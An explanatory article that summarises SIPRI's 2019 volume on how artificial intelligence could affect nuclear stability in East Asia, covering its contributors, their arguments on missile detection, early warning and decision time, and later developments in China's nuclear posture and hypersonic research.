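# SIPRI's 2019 volume on artificial intelligence and nuclear risk in East Asia

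## What is the volume, and who wrote it?

*East Asian Perspectives* is a collection of essays about how artificial intelligence (AI) could change the risk of nuclear war in East Asia. It is the second of three volumes that share the main title *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), an independent institute that studies conflict and arms control, published it in October 2019. Lora Saalman, an American specialist in Chinese nuclear policy, edited the volume, which has 15 chapters by 13 authors from China, South Korea, Japan, Russia and the United States.

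The volume's central claim is what Saalman calls a "paradox of perceptions". Countries with weaker forces see AI as a way to compensate, through earlier warning of attack, faster reactions and unmanned craft with long endurance. They also fear that AI will embolden stronger countries to try a disarming first strike, an attack that destroys an opponent's nuclear weapons before it can use them. The evidence is mostly what experts in the region wrote and said, so it supports claims about what governments may believe much better than claims about what AI can do.

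"Weak" is relative here. North Korea has a modest number of missiles, and China has a much smaller arsenal than the United States. Russia's nuclear arsenal is comparable to the American one, but its economy in 2018 was only about a fifth the size of America's, according to figures from Vasily Kashin, one of the Russian authors. In a short summary of the volume's argument, Saalman (2020) gave China and Russia as examples of countries that find AI attractive because they doubt their early-warning systems.

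The contributors differ on how much AI matters. Saalman reports a prevailing view that AI is "the ultimate equalizer", even more so than nuclear weapons, but she judges that it mostly enhances existing systems. Jiang Tianjiao, a Chinese arms control specialist, thinks people have probably exaggerated its strategic effect. Li Xiang, an engineer at a Chinese shipbuilding information centre, argues that strong AI reduces stability in cyberspace if only one power has it, but that two rivals who both have it can probably deter each other.

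### Basic concepts

Deterrence means persuading an opponent not to attack by convincing it that an attack would fail or leave it worse off. Missile defence deters by denial, because the attacker expects its missiles to be intercepted, and a nuclear arsenal deters by punishment, because it expects retaliation.

Punishment is a credible threat only if the victim can still retaliate after the attack, an ability called second-strike capability. Submarines that carry nuclear missiles are the usual example, because an attacker might destroy every airfield and missile silo in a country and still face missiles from a submarine it never found. China relies on mobile missiles and on an attacker's doubt that it could find them all.

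The volume uses the nuclear analyst Pavel Podvig's definition of strategic stability, a state of affairs in which countries are confident that their adversaries could not "undermine their nuclear deterrent capability" by nuclear, conventional, cyber or other means. Because this definition depends on confidence, stability would be lost if a country came to believe that a rival's software could locate all its submarines, even if the software did not work. Jean-Marc Rickli of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy similarly concluded, in the project's Euro-Atlantic volume, which Boulanin (2019) edited under the same main title, that a state might take destabilising action merely because it believed a rival could defeat its second strike.

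Crisis stability, a narrower idea, exists when neither side has an incentive to strike first with nuclear weapons, even in a crisis. It fails if two rivals can each destroy the other's missiles on the ground, because whichever side waits may lose its missiles. Arie Koichi, one of the Japanese authors, sees this danger in North Korea, which might use its few missiles for fear of losing them. Cai Cuihong, a professor at Fudan University in Shanghai, explains that the cold war concept of strategic stability combined crisis stability with arms race stability, in which neither side has reason to build more weapons. She prefers a broader concept, "complex strategic stability", so authors who use the term "strategic stability" do not always mean the same thing.

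Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, procedures and systems that warn of an attack, inform leaders and carry their orders to the forces. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning satellite wrongly signalled an American missile attack, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. Li cites this case to argue that humans must keep ultimate control of nuclear weapons.

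Japan and South Korea have no nuclear weapons and depend on extended deterrence, the American promise to defend them, with nuclear weapons if necessary. If North Korea attacked Seoul, for example, it would risk American retaliation. Arie argued that AI in the nuclear forces of China, Russia and the United States could weaken this deterrence, and he wanted the nuclear powers to consult both countries about the risk.

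Saalman took two more definitions from the Euro-Atlantic volume. The first describes artificial intelligence as a "catch-all term" for techniques that let computers and robots solve problems that had previously "yielded only to human cognition". The second, of nuclear weapon systems, covers warheads, the means of delivering them, command and control, early warning, and intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance. It also includes long-range precision missiles, armed drones and missile defences as relevant non-nuclear weapons. It is broad enough to include a program that only sorts satellite photographs, if those photographs help an air force find missile launchers.

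Machine learning is a way of making software without writing out every rule by hand. Boulanin gives the example of telling cats from dogs, a difference that programmers find hard to state mathematically. Instead, they give a program many pictures, and it finds statistical patterns that separate the two. The same method can tell a missile launcher from a lorry. It needs large amounts of good data, which makes it hard to apply to early warning of nuclear attack, because there are no recordings of real nuclear missile attacks for a program to learn from.

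Autonomy is a machine's ability to carry out a task without human input. An underwater drone that steers around obstacles after its operators lose contact with it is autonomous. Autonomy does not require machine learning. According to Li, the Soviet Union's cold war Dead Hand system would have launched missiles automatically once its seismic, light, radiation and pressure sensors detected a nuclear attack.

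Boulanin limited the Euro-Atlantic volume to "narrow" AI, meaning programs that do one kind of task, such as recognising objects or playing a game. He wrote before the general-purpose models now in everyday use appeared, and he expected general-purpose AI to remain science fiction for the foreseeable future. Saalman followed his terminology in the East Asia volume.

### The project and the Beijing workshop

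The volume came out of a two-year SIPRI project with money from the Carnegie Corporation of New York, a foundation. The researchers asked whether machine learning and autonomy could become the focus of an arms race among nuclear-armed states, and how this would affect strategic stability and nuclear risk within and between regions. Vincent Boulanin edited the project's volume on the Euro-Atlantic region, and Petr Topychkanov edited the one on South Asia. Project staff held four workshops, in Stockholm in May 2018, Beijing in September 2018, Sri Lanka in February 2019 and New York in May 2019 (SIPRI 2019).

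The organisers hypothesised that AI would affect each region differently. Separate volumes help collect regional views, but they don't test that hypothesis well, because a difference between two volumes may only reflect who was chosen to write them.

SIPRI held the Beijing workshop on 6 and 7 September 2018 with the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a state-run research institute. SIPRI counted more than 35 participants from the United States, Russia, China, Japan, South Korea, India and Pakistan. They were academics and specialists in technology, law, diplomacy and military affairs. The Russian International Affairs Council (RIAC), a Moscow think tank that had three representatives there, also lists experts from France and Britain, but neither organization lists anyone from North Korea.

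The programme consisted of panel discussions and two break-out sessions, in which smaller groups worked through scenarios in settings such as the South China Sea and the Korean Peninsula and looked for ways to reduce the risks. According to Saalman, the scenarios suggested that pre-emption is more likely to happen outside the nuclear sphere, for example in cyberspace. According to a longer account by RIAC, participants worried most that unmanned craft might collide, that operators might lose control of one, or that a state might steal an enemy's drone. China had set a recent precedent in December 2016, when it seized an American underwater drone near the Philippines, which it later returned.

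RIAC also reports that participants agreed that nuclear powers would soon use machine learning to modernise their strategic weapons. They thought better early warning could give commanders more time to decide. They also foresaw an "acceleration race", in which each side's faster decisions push the other to find faster weapons, until weaker powers are tempted to automate retaliation.

Such exercises are limited evidence of how a real crisis would go. One American participant complained that the exercises follow too linear a sequence of events, when a real crisis would involve many incidents and actors at once. Saalman also identifies most speakers at the workshop only by nationality, as "a Chinese expert" or "a US participant", so readers cannot tell whether a speaker is a serving officer or a professor.

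### The authors

Most of the essays are expanded versions of talks from Beijing. The authors held these posts when the volume appeared:

| Author | Country | Post | Subject (chapter) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li Xiang | China | Assistant engineer, China Shipbuilding Information Center | Weapons and arms control (2) |
| Liu Yangyue | China | Associate professor, National University of Defense Technology | Deterrence in cyberspace (3) |
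| Su Fei | China | Researcher, SIPRI | The Korean peninsula (6) |
| Jiang Tianjiao | China | Assistant professor, Shanghai International Studies University | Effects on warfare (9) |
| Cai Cuihong | China | Professor, Fudan University | Strategic stability (10) |
| Hwang Ji-Hwan | South Korea | Associate professor, University of Seoul | Machine learning in the two Koreas (5) |
| Hwang Il-Soon | South Korea | Professor of nuclear engineering, Seoul National University | Nuclear-powered autonomous weapons (12) |
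| Kim Ji-Sun | South Korea | Professor of nuclear engineering, Seoul National University | Nuclear-powered autonomous weapons (12) |
| Arie Koichi | Japan | Senior researcher, National Institute for Defense Studies | East Asian security (13) |
| Nishida Michiru | Japan | Head of the Disarmament Unit, Ministry of Foreign Affairs | Arms control (14) |
| Vasily Kashin | Russia | Senior fellow, Higher School of Economics and Russian Academy of Science | Russian military AI (7) |
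| Vadim Kozyulin | Russia | Project director, PIR Center, Moscow | Regulation of military AI (11) |
| Lora Saalman | United States | Associate senior fellow, SIPRI | Introduction, Chinese weapons, conclusions (1, 4, 8, 15) |

Five authors are from China, more than from any other country, but Saalman, an American scholar, wrote both chapters on China's own weapon programmes. One covers hypersonic glide vehicles (manoeuvrable vehicles that glide to a target at more than five times the speed of sound) and the other covers unmanned platforms. She relied mainly on Chinese technical literature, and reviewed 904 articles, papers and books for the chapter on unmanned platforms. Part of what the volume presents as the Chinese view is therefore her interpretation of Chinese papers.

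She was well qualified to read them. She was the first US citizen to earn a doctorate from the international relations department of Tsinghua University in Beijing, and she did all her coursework in Chinese. It is harder to infer policy from the papers, because an engineering article shows what a laboratory studied, and the armed forces may never build it. Li, a Chinese author, supports her on one important point by also describing a fear that American AI could expose China's nuclear forces to a first strike.

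Saalman also translated the essays by Li, Jiang and Cai, so she wrote the English text of seven of the 15 chapters, including her own four.

The volume has no North Korean author. Hwang Ji-Hwan and Su Fei describe the country using university journals, press reports and other open sources, and Hwang calls it a "black box". The volume also has no chapter on American military AI, although fear of American weapons recurs in the Chinese and Russian essays. The Euro-Atlantic volume covers that subject in a chapter on the modernisation of US nuclear forces by Page Stoutland of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit organisation. It also has a chapter by a computer scientist on the limits of autonomous systems. The East Asian volume's contributors are mostly scholars of politics and security, and none of their biographies mentions research in machine learning.

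Five of the 13 authors come from countries without nuclear weapons. One East Asian participant in Beijing defended this wide view of the region by arguing that any state there could count as the equivalent of a nuclear power because of its effect on stability. Saalman credits the Japanese and South Korean authors with some of the fullest discussions of arms control.

All the authors express their own views, not those of SIPRI, CICIR or their employers. But some held official positions, which can limit what a person publishes. Arie was a lieutenant colonel in Japan's army, and Nishida was a diplomat. Saalman noticed that Japanese experts focused on China, Russia and the United States, and that the state of Japan's own military AI remained unclear. She thought this focus was understandable given their positions.

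### The setting and the plan of the book

The authors wrote when relations between the nuclear powers were poor. In July 2017 China's State Council issued its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, a national programme that ties civilian research to military use. That September Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, said that whoever led in AI would rule the world. In February 2018 the US Department of Defense published its Nuclear Posture Review, a statement of nuclear policy that proposed less powerful ("low-yield") nuclear missiles for submarines. On 1 March 2018 Putin announced new nuclear weapons, including an unmanned underwater vehicle with intercontinental range, later named Poseidon.

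Analysts widely saw the American low-yield missiles as an answer to Russia, which American planners suspected of intending to use nuclear weapons early to end a conventional war on its own terms. According to Saalman, the missiles also deepened China's sense of encirclement. American policy towards Russia could thus change Chinese policy, which helps to explain why a book on East Asia has two Russian authors.

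The seven chapters of Part I cover technology: strategic weapons, cyberspace, hypersonic vehicles, and military AI in the two Koreas, Russia and China. The six chapters of Part II cover the future of strategic stability and arms control. The volume opens with an introduction by Saalman and closes with her conclusions.

Saalman presented the results in Chinese at two security conferences in Beijing in October 2019, according to the EastWest Institute's *Dr. Saalman Speaks at 9th Beijing Xiangshan Forum in Beijing*. SIPRI and the Swedish embassy held a launch in Seoul on 24 February 2020. SIPRI lists the panelists as Saalman, Nishida, Kozyulin and Hwang Il-Soon.

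Asia Times reported some of their comments. Hwang said that nuclear energy specialists had decided that AI could control minor conditions at most and that a human operator was necessary. Kozyulin knew of no military or political leader who was ready to give control to AI, but he expected leaders to do so one day because the time for decisions was shrinking. Nishida wanted a ban on weapons like Poseidon because of their effects on the environment and strategic stability, though he acknowledged that Russia regards Poseidon as stabilising.

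## How could AI make nuclear war more or less likely?

Li Xiang makes the volume's clearest argument that AI could lead to nuclear war. It concerns China, whose arsenal is small enough that a rival might hope to destroy all of it. Several other chapters build on the same fear.

### Finding China's missiles

China's mobile missiles deter the United States because it cannot be sure of destroying them all in a first strike, and even one or two surviving missiles could destroy a city. Li calls this doubt "first-strike uncertainty".

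A disarming strike is very hard to carry out, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose China has 50 mobile launchers and an attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all 50 is 0.95 to the power of 50, or about 8%. If better reconnaissance raises the chance for each launcher to 99%, the chance of destroying them all rises to about 61%. A modest improvement in finding launchers could therefore remove much of the uncertainty that protects China. In practice the chances would not be independent, since one good type of decoy might fool the attacker's software everywhere.

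Li expects AI to make Chinese missiles easier to find because it is good at recognising patterns in still images. The United States could use software to work out, from satellite and long-range drone pictures, the rules China follows in deploying its missiles, the routes they take and their likely launch sites. American leaders would then be more confident in a first strike, and China would keep its weapons on higher alert to maintain a credible deterrent. Both sides would be more inclined to strike first, which would raise the risk of nuclear war.

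The weakest step in Li's argument is the one from better reconnaissance to a successful strike, because China can also use AI to hide its missiles. Li himself recommends this, suggesting that software could plan missile routes around the patterns of satellite reconnaissance and that AI could improve camouflage and decoys. His conclusion depends on whether AI would help the searching side or the hiding side more, which he does not estimate.

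He makes a similar argument about submarines. AI could help a navy recognise the sound of an enemy submarine, and underwater drones could approach it for a closer look. Submarines that carry nuclear missiles would then be easier to destroy, which would weaken deterrence. But Li also thinks better identification could prevent a navy from sinking a nuclear-armed submarine by mistake while hunting for other submarines in a conventional war. An unmanned vehicle hunting submarines could cause the same accident if it misidentified its target, and its operators might be unable to recall it because radio signals travel poorly under water.

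Li's main evidence is a University of Missouri study, *Rapid broad area search and detection of Chinese surface-to-air missile sites* (Marcum, Davis and colleagues, 2017). By his account, researchers trained a program on 2,200 satellite images, and it found Chinese missile positions in 42 minutes with about 90% accuracy, when a person would have needed nearly 60 hours. Li calls the targets "air-to-air" missile positions, but the researchers were looking for ground-based batteries that shoot down aircraft.

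The other figures also need correction. The researchers did collect about 2,200 images of such sites from around the world, but they trained the program that searched China on images of only 94 Chinese sites. They rotated, mirrored and shifted these to make nearly 900,000 training images. The program then scanned about 88,600 square kilometres near the coast opposite Taiwan, an area with 16 real sites. In about 13 hours of computing, it produced some 2,100 candidate locations, or about 130 for every real site. Four people with no experience of satellite imagery checked the candidates in an average of 42 minutes.

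The 90% score combines the share of real sites the four people found with the share of their reports that were correct. Three more experienced people, who searched the area by eye in about 60 hours, got almost exactly the same score. The program therefore saved a lot of labour but did not make the search more accurate.

A bigger problem for Li's argument is that surface-to-air missile sites don't move, while a mobile nuclear missile can drive away before a strike arrives. An attacker would need frequent pictures and some way to follow each vehicle between them. The program learned to recognise the layout of a site, typically four to six launch pads around a command post. Marcum and colleagues note that the launchers are not always present or visible, and that a single picture often can't show whether a site is still in use. Members of the same team again looked for fixed sites in Cannaday,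 Davis and colleagues (2020), *Broad Area Search and Detection of Surface-to-Air Missile Sites Using Spatial Fusion*.

The Missouri work therefore supports Li's claim that AI speeds up the reading of satellite pictures, and image recognition has improved since 2017. But the work doesn't show that anyone can track China's launchers. A Reuters article from June 2018, which Li cites for a different point, is closer to his subject because it described a secret Pentagon programme that used AI to look for hidden nuclear missiles.

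### Missed attacks and false alarms

Saalman is more concerned with what China might do to its own warning systems. A warning system can miss a real attack (a false negative) or report an attack that isn't happening (a false positive). In her reading, American analysts worry mostly about false positives, while Chinese analysts worry much more about false negatives because they doubt their systems would detect a fast, stealthy precision strike.

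China's 2015 military strategy included the concept of "rapid response". The 2019 version did not, but Saalman still found the idea in Chinese technical writing. She expects the fear of missing an attack to encourage automation in command and control, including systems that could support launch on warning, which means firing after an incoming attack is detected but before it lands. Systems meant to avoid missing a real attack could then report a false one, and missiles could be launched before anyone discovered the mistake.

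Another invented example shows why the two errors are linked. Suppose that the chance of an attack in any one warning period is 1 in 10,000, and that a military can choose between a strict and a loose setting for its alarm. Over 10 million periods there would be 1,000 attacks, with these results:

| | Strict setting | Loose setting |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of detecting an attack | 90% | 99% |
| Chance of a false alarm in a period | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
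| Attacks detected | 900 | 990 |
| Attacks missed | 100 | 10 |
| False alarms | About 100 | About 10,000 |
| Share of alarms that are real | About 90% | About 9% |

The loose setting catches 90 more attacks but adds about 9,900 false alarms. Because attacks are rare, even a small error rate produces far more false alarms than real ones.

The share of alarms that are real also depends on how likely an attack was to begin with. If leaders in a crisis put the chance of attack at 1 in 100, the same arithmetic gives about a 91% chance that an alarm from the loose setting is real. Leaders who overestimate their enemy's hostility would therefore trust a false alarm too much.

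Better sensors and software could reduce both false alarms and missed attacks, but someone would still have to choose how strict the warning system should be. A country that expects its missiles to survive can choose a strict setting, because it can wait until the first warhead explodes and still retaliate. But if it expects to lose them, it has a reason to choose a loose setting and fire early. The danger Li sees in reconnaissance therefore increases the danger Saalman sees in warning systems. Saalman accepts that China might instead feel safer if better reconnaissance and more reliable weapons assured its ability to retaliate.

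Her evidence for the danger is weaker than her reasoning. She reports that Chinese technical writing on these systems contains little or no discussion of keeping a human "in the loop", which means requiring a person to approve the machine's action. But engineers may leave this out because commanders decide it, and China's leader has since endorsed human control over the use of nuclear weapons.

### Less time to decide

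Vadim Kozyulin worries about the speed of decisions. AI greatly shortens the time needed to analyse data from satellites, radar and other sources. He argues that militaries will gradually hand over the collection and processing of data to AI, and then operations, because people can't keep up. He calls this "strategic time pressure".

Kozyulin predicts that people will give machines less detailed orders over time. At first, a user tells the software what to do at every point. Later, the software works out its own way between the points. Eventually, the user states only an objective, such as patrolling and securing an area.

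Kozyulin compares this future to the stock exchange, where people set the priorities and trading programs make thousands of transactions a day. A commander might similarly choose from a few scenarios compiled by a program and press a button to start one. The commander would still formally make the decision, but might have too little time to judge whether the options were good.

The comparison with trading firms fits conventional fighting better than nuclear war. Trading firms make so many transactions that they can learn from their errors, but nuclear commanders get no such practice. Software also doesn't shorten the roughly half an hour an intercontinental missile takes to reach its target, so earlier detection would give leaders more time. They are short of time mainly if they plan to fire before the missile lands, or if the enemy can attack from much closer. The time pressure Kozyulin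 describes could still affect nuclear forces indirectly, if fast exchanges between drones or cyberweapons made a conventional war spread before leaders understood it.

### Cai's five pathways

Cai Cuihong considers a much wider range of effects. The cold war idea of strategic stability concerned two superpowers and their nuclear weapons. She reasons that nuclear weapons protect only a country's core interest, the safety of its central territory from large-scale attack, and that countries have many other interests to defend. Her "complex strategic stability" is therefore a balance among many countries. It also depends on conventional and cyber forces, economic ties, how states behave and the institutions they build. AI could change this balance through five pathways:

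| Pathway | How AI could reduce stability | How AI could increase stability |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Hackers corrupt a system that tracks missiles, and it reports an attack | Accurate tracking makes each side's actions more visible and builds trust |
| Conventional forces | Advanced countries can attack at less risk and threaten an opponent's ability to retaliate | Both sides see the battlefield more clearly and have less motive to start a war |
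| National power | The leading country takes most of the economic and military gains | Other countries catch up within a year or two, when it once took decades |
| Behaviour in a crisis | Interference makes a reconnaissance drone crash, and the other side reads this as an attack | No example |
| Psychology | Fear of falling behind leads to an arms race | No example |

Cai concludes that the effects may be negative in most cases. The first two stabilising effects depend on transparency, which Li fears. China would have less reason to panic if it could see that American forces were not preparing an attack, but the United States would have more reason to consider a first strike if it could see where every Chinese launcher was. Cai recognises this problem, writing that better tracking would hurt China and Russia most because they rely on mobile missiles.

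Her framework is useful as a checklist but hard to test, because she gives no weights to the pathways and some of the effects point in opposite directions. The framework is consistent with the leading country pulling ahead and with the opposite result.

Cai cites a report for her most specific prediction, that AI is "likely" to break down the nuclear balance and make current means of deterrence fail by 2040. The report is Geist and Lohn's *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, which RAND, an American research organisation, published in 2018 after three workshops with experts. In the abstract, as OODA Loop reproduces it, Geist and Lohn make the weaker claim that AI "has the potential to exacerbate emerging challenges" to nuclear stability by 2040, even if technical progress is modest.

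RAND's news release, preserved in domain-b's *By 2040, artificial intelligence could upend nuclear stability*, also says that AI might eventually become stabilising by making fewer errors than people do. In the release, Lohn worried that governments might feel pressure to use AI before it was mature. Cai restated a warning about a possible outcome as a forecast that it was probable.

### Jiang's doubts

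Jiang Tianjiao shares the fear that AI, combined with satellites and drones, could find an opponent's nuclear forces more accurately. He also thinks unmanned weapons could make governments more willing to fight, because fewer of their own soldiers would die. Yet he suspects that people have exaggerated AI's strategic importance, as they did with cyberweapons. There were few real cases to study in 2019, and he draws on a traditional Chinese view that technology alone cannot decide a war.

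Jiang's main argument is that AI can help an army defeat an opponent more efficiently but may contribute much less to deterrence, which depends on influencing what other people decide. He cites the political scientists Robert Jervis and Richard Ned Lebow, who argued in the 1980s that deterrence theory assumes a rationality that real leaders lack. History, culture and religion bias leaders, and government departments compete to influence them.

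Jiang's point is a good reply to anyone who infers the risk of war directly from the quality of the technology. It is less effective against Li, whose argument also depends on human judgement. If leaders are biased, they may overestimate a rival's AI and put their missiles on alert for no good reason. Jiang's point implies that the effect of AI is harder to predict, not that it is smaller.

### China's nuclear forces since 2019

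Saalman wrote in the 2019 volume that China was expanding its arsenal at a "relatively modest pace", but that description soon became outdated. In its latest annual report on China's military, released on 23 December 2025, the US Department of Defense put China's stockpile in the low 600s through 2024 and expected more than 1,000 warheads by 2030, according to Breaking Defense's *China military buildup leaves US increasingly vulnerable* (2025). Production had slowed compared with earlier years. China's force is still much smaller than those of the United States, which has about 3,700 warheads, and Russia, which has about 4,300.

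The department also judged that China had probably loaded more than 100 missile silos to support an "early warning counterstrike", in which China would launch after detecting an attack but before the first enemy warhead exploded. The department described this as similar to launch on warning and thought that China "probably made progress" towards it in 2024, according to California Insider's *5 Key Findings From the Pentagon Report on China's Military*. The Washington Times (2025) reported that Chinese satellites can detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre in three to four minutes. In December 2024, China also fired several intercontinental missiles in rapid succession, as an early warning counterstrike would require.

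These are one government's estimates of a rival, and they may be too high or too low. Schneider (2026), in *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities*, argues that the Pentagon has a poor record of judging how fast China's arsenal is growing and cites complaints that its past estimates were too low.

If the estimates are roughly right, Chinese policy has moved in the direction Li and Saalman expected. Li expected a higher level of alert, and Saalman expected greater reliance on early warning. The new posture is compatible with China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first, but only if the warning is correct.

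The evidence that AI caused these changes is much weaker. The Pentagon's findings concern satellites, silos and launches, and American missile defences or precision weapons could have prompted the same changes. The silos also don't fully fit Li's account. He expected China to protect its mobile missiles from discovery, but a silo can't move, and the Pentagon has published the locations of all three silo fields. Filling silos means relying more on large numbers and early launch than on concealment.

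The reported warning times also matter for Kozyulin's argument. If an alert takes four minutes and the missile flies for 30, Chinese leaders have at most 26 minutes to check the warning, decide and fire. They would have less time without the satellites, but if they plan to launch before impact, they must still decide under pressure.

Researchers have recently paid more attention to AI outside nuclear forces. In a SIPRI paper of June 2025, Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer argued that conventional uses of AI can also lead to nuclear escalation, because conventional and nuclear forces often share equipment. American early-warning satellites, for example, detect both nuclear and conventional attacks. If an enemy used AI in a cyberattack on one of these satellites, hoping only to win a conventional battle, the United States might conclude that its nuclear deterrent was under attack. This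 argument supports the pathway that Cai called behavioural risk.

Chernavskikh and Palayer also warned about software that advises commanders. Such software can make recommendations without explaining them, and people tend to trust machines too readily, so it may make a commander more likely to act. They analysed how escalation could happen but didn't measure how often it would. They described the effect of military AI on nuclear escalation as "relatively underexplored", and left open whether AI creates new risks or mainly worsens old ones.

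## What did the volume report about military AI in each country?

Governments keep most of their military AI secret, so the volume relied on open sources, which were uneven. Saalman had hundreds of Chinese papers to read, while those who wrote about North Korea had only a few.

### China's hypersonic glide vehicles

A ballistic warhead follows a predictable arc, so a defender can work out where to meet it. A glide vehicle can turn on the way to its target, which makes it much harder to intercept.

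The same turns make the vehicle hard to control. The air thickens as the vehicle descends, the forces on it change within moments, and a movement in one direction disturbs its balance in others. An ordinary autopilot relies on equations that predict how the vehicle will respond to its control flaps, but these equations are partly wrong because engineers cannot measure all the forces in advance.

A neural network, a program that learns by adjusting the strength of many simple linked calculations, can estimate the error. In an example with invented numbers, the equations predict that moving a flap by 2 degrees will turn the nose at 1 degree per second, but it turns at only 0.8. The network estimates the shortfall, and the controller moves the flap by 2.5 degrees to make up for it. The controller repeats this correction many times a second.

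Several of the Chinese teams used "radial basis function" networks, which calculate the error as a weighted sum:

error(x) ≈ w₁φ₁(x) + w₂φ₂(x) + … + wₙφₙ(x)

Here x stands for the flight conditions, such as speed and altitude. Each φ is a bell-shaped curve that peaks at one combination of conditions, and the controller adjusts the weights w during flight. It can therefore correct its estimate for thin air without making its estimate for thick air worse. These networks keep a vehicle on course but don't choose targets or decide whether to launch.

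Saalman reviewed more than 300 Chinese articles on hypersonic glide vehicles, building on a database of 3,000 papers on hypersonic technology and AI. She found that Chinese researchers had stopped relying on foreign models and were developing their own, often in teams from several institutes. A decade earlier, Chinese articles had focused on countering glide vehicles. Of the articles she reviewed, only one dealt explicitly with improving interception, and the vast majority were about penetrating missile defences. She inferred that China was moving towards a more offensive strategy, regardless of its official doctrine.

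Her count probably understates Chinese work on defence. To intercept a glide vehicle, a defender must track it and predict where it will go. At least three of the roughly 20 Chinese papers in her notes are about tracking or prediction. Zhang Kai and Xiong Jiajun, who wrote one of them, call the vehicle a "target" in its Chinese title. Both also worked on Han, Xiong and colleagues (2018), *Decomposition ensemble trajectory prediction algorithm for hypersonic vehicle*, which came from the early-warning department of China's Air Force Early Warning Academy. Scientists at that academy later used AI to predict the paths of glide weapons and said one purpose was interception, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese researchers say they have developed AI to predict course of hypersonic missiles*.

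Other Chinese institutes did similar work. *Trajectory prediction of hypersonic vehicle based on adaptive IMM* (Zhai, Lei and colleagues, 2016) came from an air force school of air and missile defence three years before Saalman's chapter appeared. Two institutions on her list of those developing glide vehicles have since published research for defenders. *Intelligent Trajectory Prediction Algorithm for Hypersonic Vehicle Based on Sparse Associative Structure Model* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024), from the National University of Defense Technology, described prediction as important for interception. *Deep neural network based footprint prediction and attack intention* (2023), from Beihang University, was written to help "the defensive side" work out which targets a vehicle could reach. Some tracking research may also help China test its own vehicles, so the balance between attack and defence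 is uncertain.

Even a correct count would be weak evidence about strategy. A country that expects to lose most of its missiles in an enemy's first strike needs the rest to get through that enemy's defences. Research on penetrating defences therefore fits a policy of retaliation as well as one of attack.

Saalman also argued that China wanted to evade American defences globally as well as regionally. As evidence of longer range, she noted that over a third of the recent papers concerned "near-space" vehicles and that some discussed "global approximation". But near space is the band of altitude between about 20 and 100 kilometres, where shorter-range gliders also fly. In neural network research, global approximation normally means imitating a mathematical function across all its inputs, which has nothing to do with distance. Testimony from the Carnegie Endowment (2017), an American think tank,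 had described the programme as more modest. It noted the short range of China's tests and suggested that the glider might be an improved version of an existing manoeuvrable warhead.

Saalman's conclusion about range has held up better than the evidence she gave for it. Osborn's *PRC Research on AI-Enabled “Intercept Avoid” Technologies For Hypersonic Missiles* (2026) cites Pentagon figures that put the range of the DF-17, which carries the glider Saalman discussed, at 2,000 kilometres and that of the newer DF-27 at 8,000 kilometres.

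She thought China's glide vehicles had a strong potential to carry nuclear warheads, because they were meant to defeat American missile defences. But missile defences also protect air bases and aircraft carriers, which China could attack with conventional warheads. The Chinese researchers she quotes give carrier groups as an example of a target. In a Pentagon report that Osborn quotes, an expert in China likewise said the DF-17 was mainly for striking foreign bases and fleets in the western Pacific.

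Engineers now program most of a glide vehicle's manoeuvres before launch, but AI may eventually let the vehicle choose more of them in flight to evade defences. In 2022 researchers at Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics proposed a neural network that would learn to choose evasive turns through deep reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. Saalman cited another paper from the same university. Osborn doubts that China has put such a network into a working weapon. He warns that neural networks can fail in situations unlike those they learned from, and that Chinese state newspapers may exaggerate what the missiles can do.

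### China's unmanned craft

Saalman reviewed 904 Chinese texts on unmanned platforms and found that the main uses of AI in them were detecting equipment faults, training and simulation, and processing sensor data. She accepted that none of these is necessarily destabilising.

Saalman worried more about swarms, groups of cheap drones that coordinate their movements. Chinese experts mainly discussed using them to hunt submarines and overcome air defences. In her scenario, the United States deploys low-yield nuclear missiles at sea, and China sends swarms to follow the vessels carrying the missiles. If a drone hit an American submarine, the crew might not know whether it was an accident or the start of an attack on American nuclear forces.

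Each step is possible, but Saalman does not show that China planned such a mission. She lists underwater swarms among the "challenging or hypothetical" areas of research. Swarms also need to exchange signals, which is difficult underwater.

Large underwater craft operating alone were closer to service. Saalman cites press reports that Lin Yang of the Shenyang Institute of Automation confirmed China was developing a series of extra-large unmanned underwater vehicles. Lin was also chief scientist of the 912 Project, a classified programme to build new military underwater robots in time for the Communist Party's centenary in 2021. China displayed very large underwater drones at its military parade in September 2025.

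Saalman identified another danger in dual-capable missiles, which can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead. An enemy who sees one coming cannot tell which it carries. This uncertainty might deter the United States from attacking, or might lead it to treat a conventional strike as a nuclear one. Her examples included the air-launched CJ-10 cruise missile and the DF-26 ballistic missile. She also listed the H-6K as a ballistic missile, but it is a bomber. AI would make the problem worse if it made such weapons more accurate, because China would then have more reason to use them in a conventional war.

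### South Korea

Hwang Ji-Hwan judged that South Korea was only beginning to apply machine learning to its armed forces and lagged behind other countries. He blamed low investment, a shortage of data, slow officials, and too little cooperation between the armed forces and industry. The government and companies were interested in a system like Project Maven, an American programme that uses AI to analyse drone video, but could not yet build one. The defence ministry had smaller projects, such as Gyun-Ma, an unmanned ground vehicle for reconnaissance.

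Su Fei describes more activity. In February 2018 the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST), a leading science university, announced a partnership with the arms company Hanwha Systems. They planned four projects:

- navigation for large unmanned underwater vehicles
- AI-based command systems
- AI-based training for aviators
- software that tracks objects

The partnership is a partial exception to Hwang's complaint about cooperation, though it was still new and Su reports only plans. In early 2019 the army also opened its own AI research centre, whose first task was to work out what the army wanted from AI.

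The South Korean project most clearly connected to nuclear risk was the Dronebot Jeontudan, a combat unit for aerial drones and ground robots that the army announced in 2017. Its main task would be to watch North Korean nuclear and missile sites, and in a war it could also launch swarm attacks. Su warned that the unit could weaken North Korea's nuclear deterrent.

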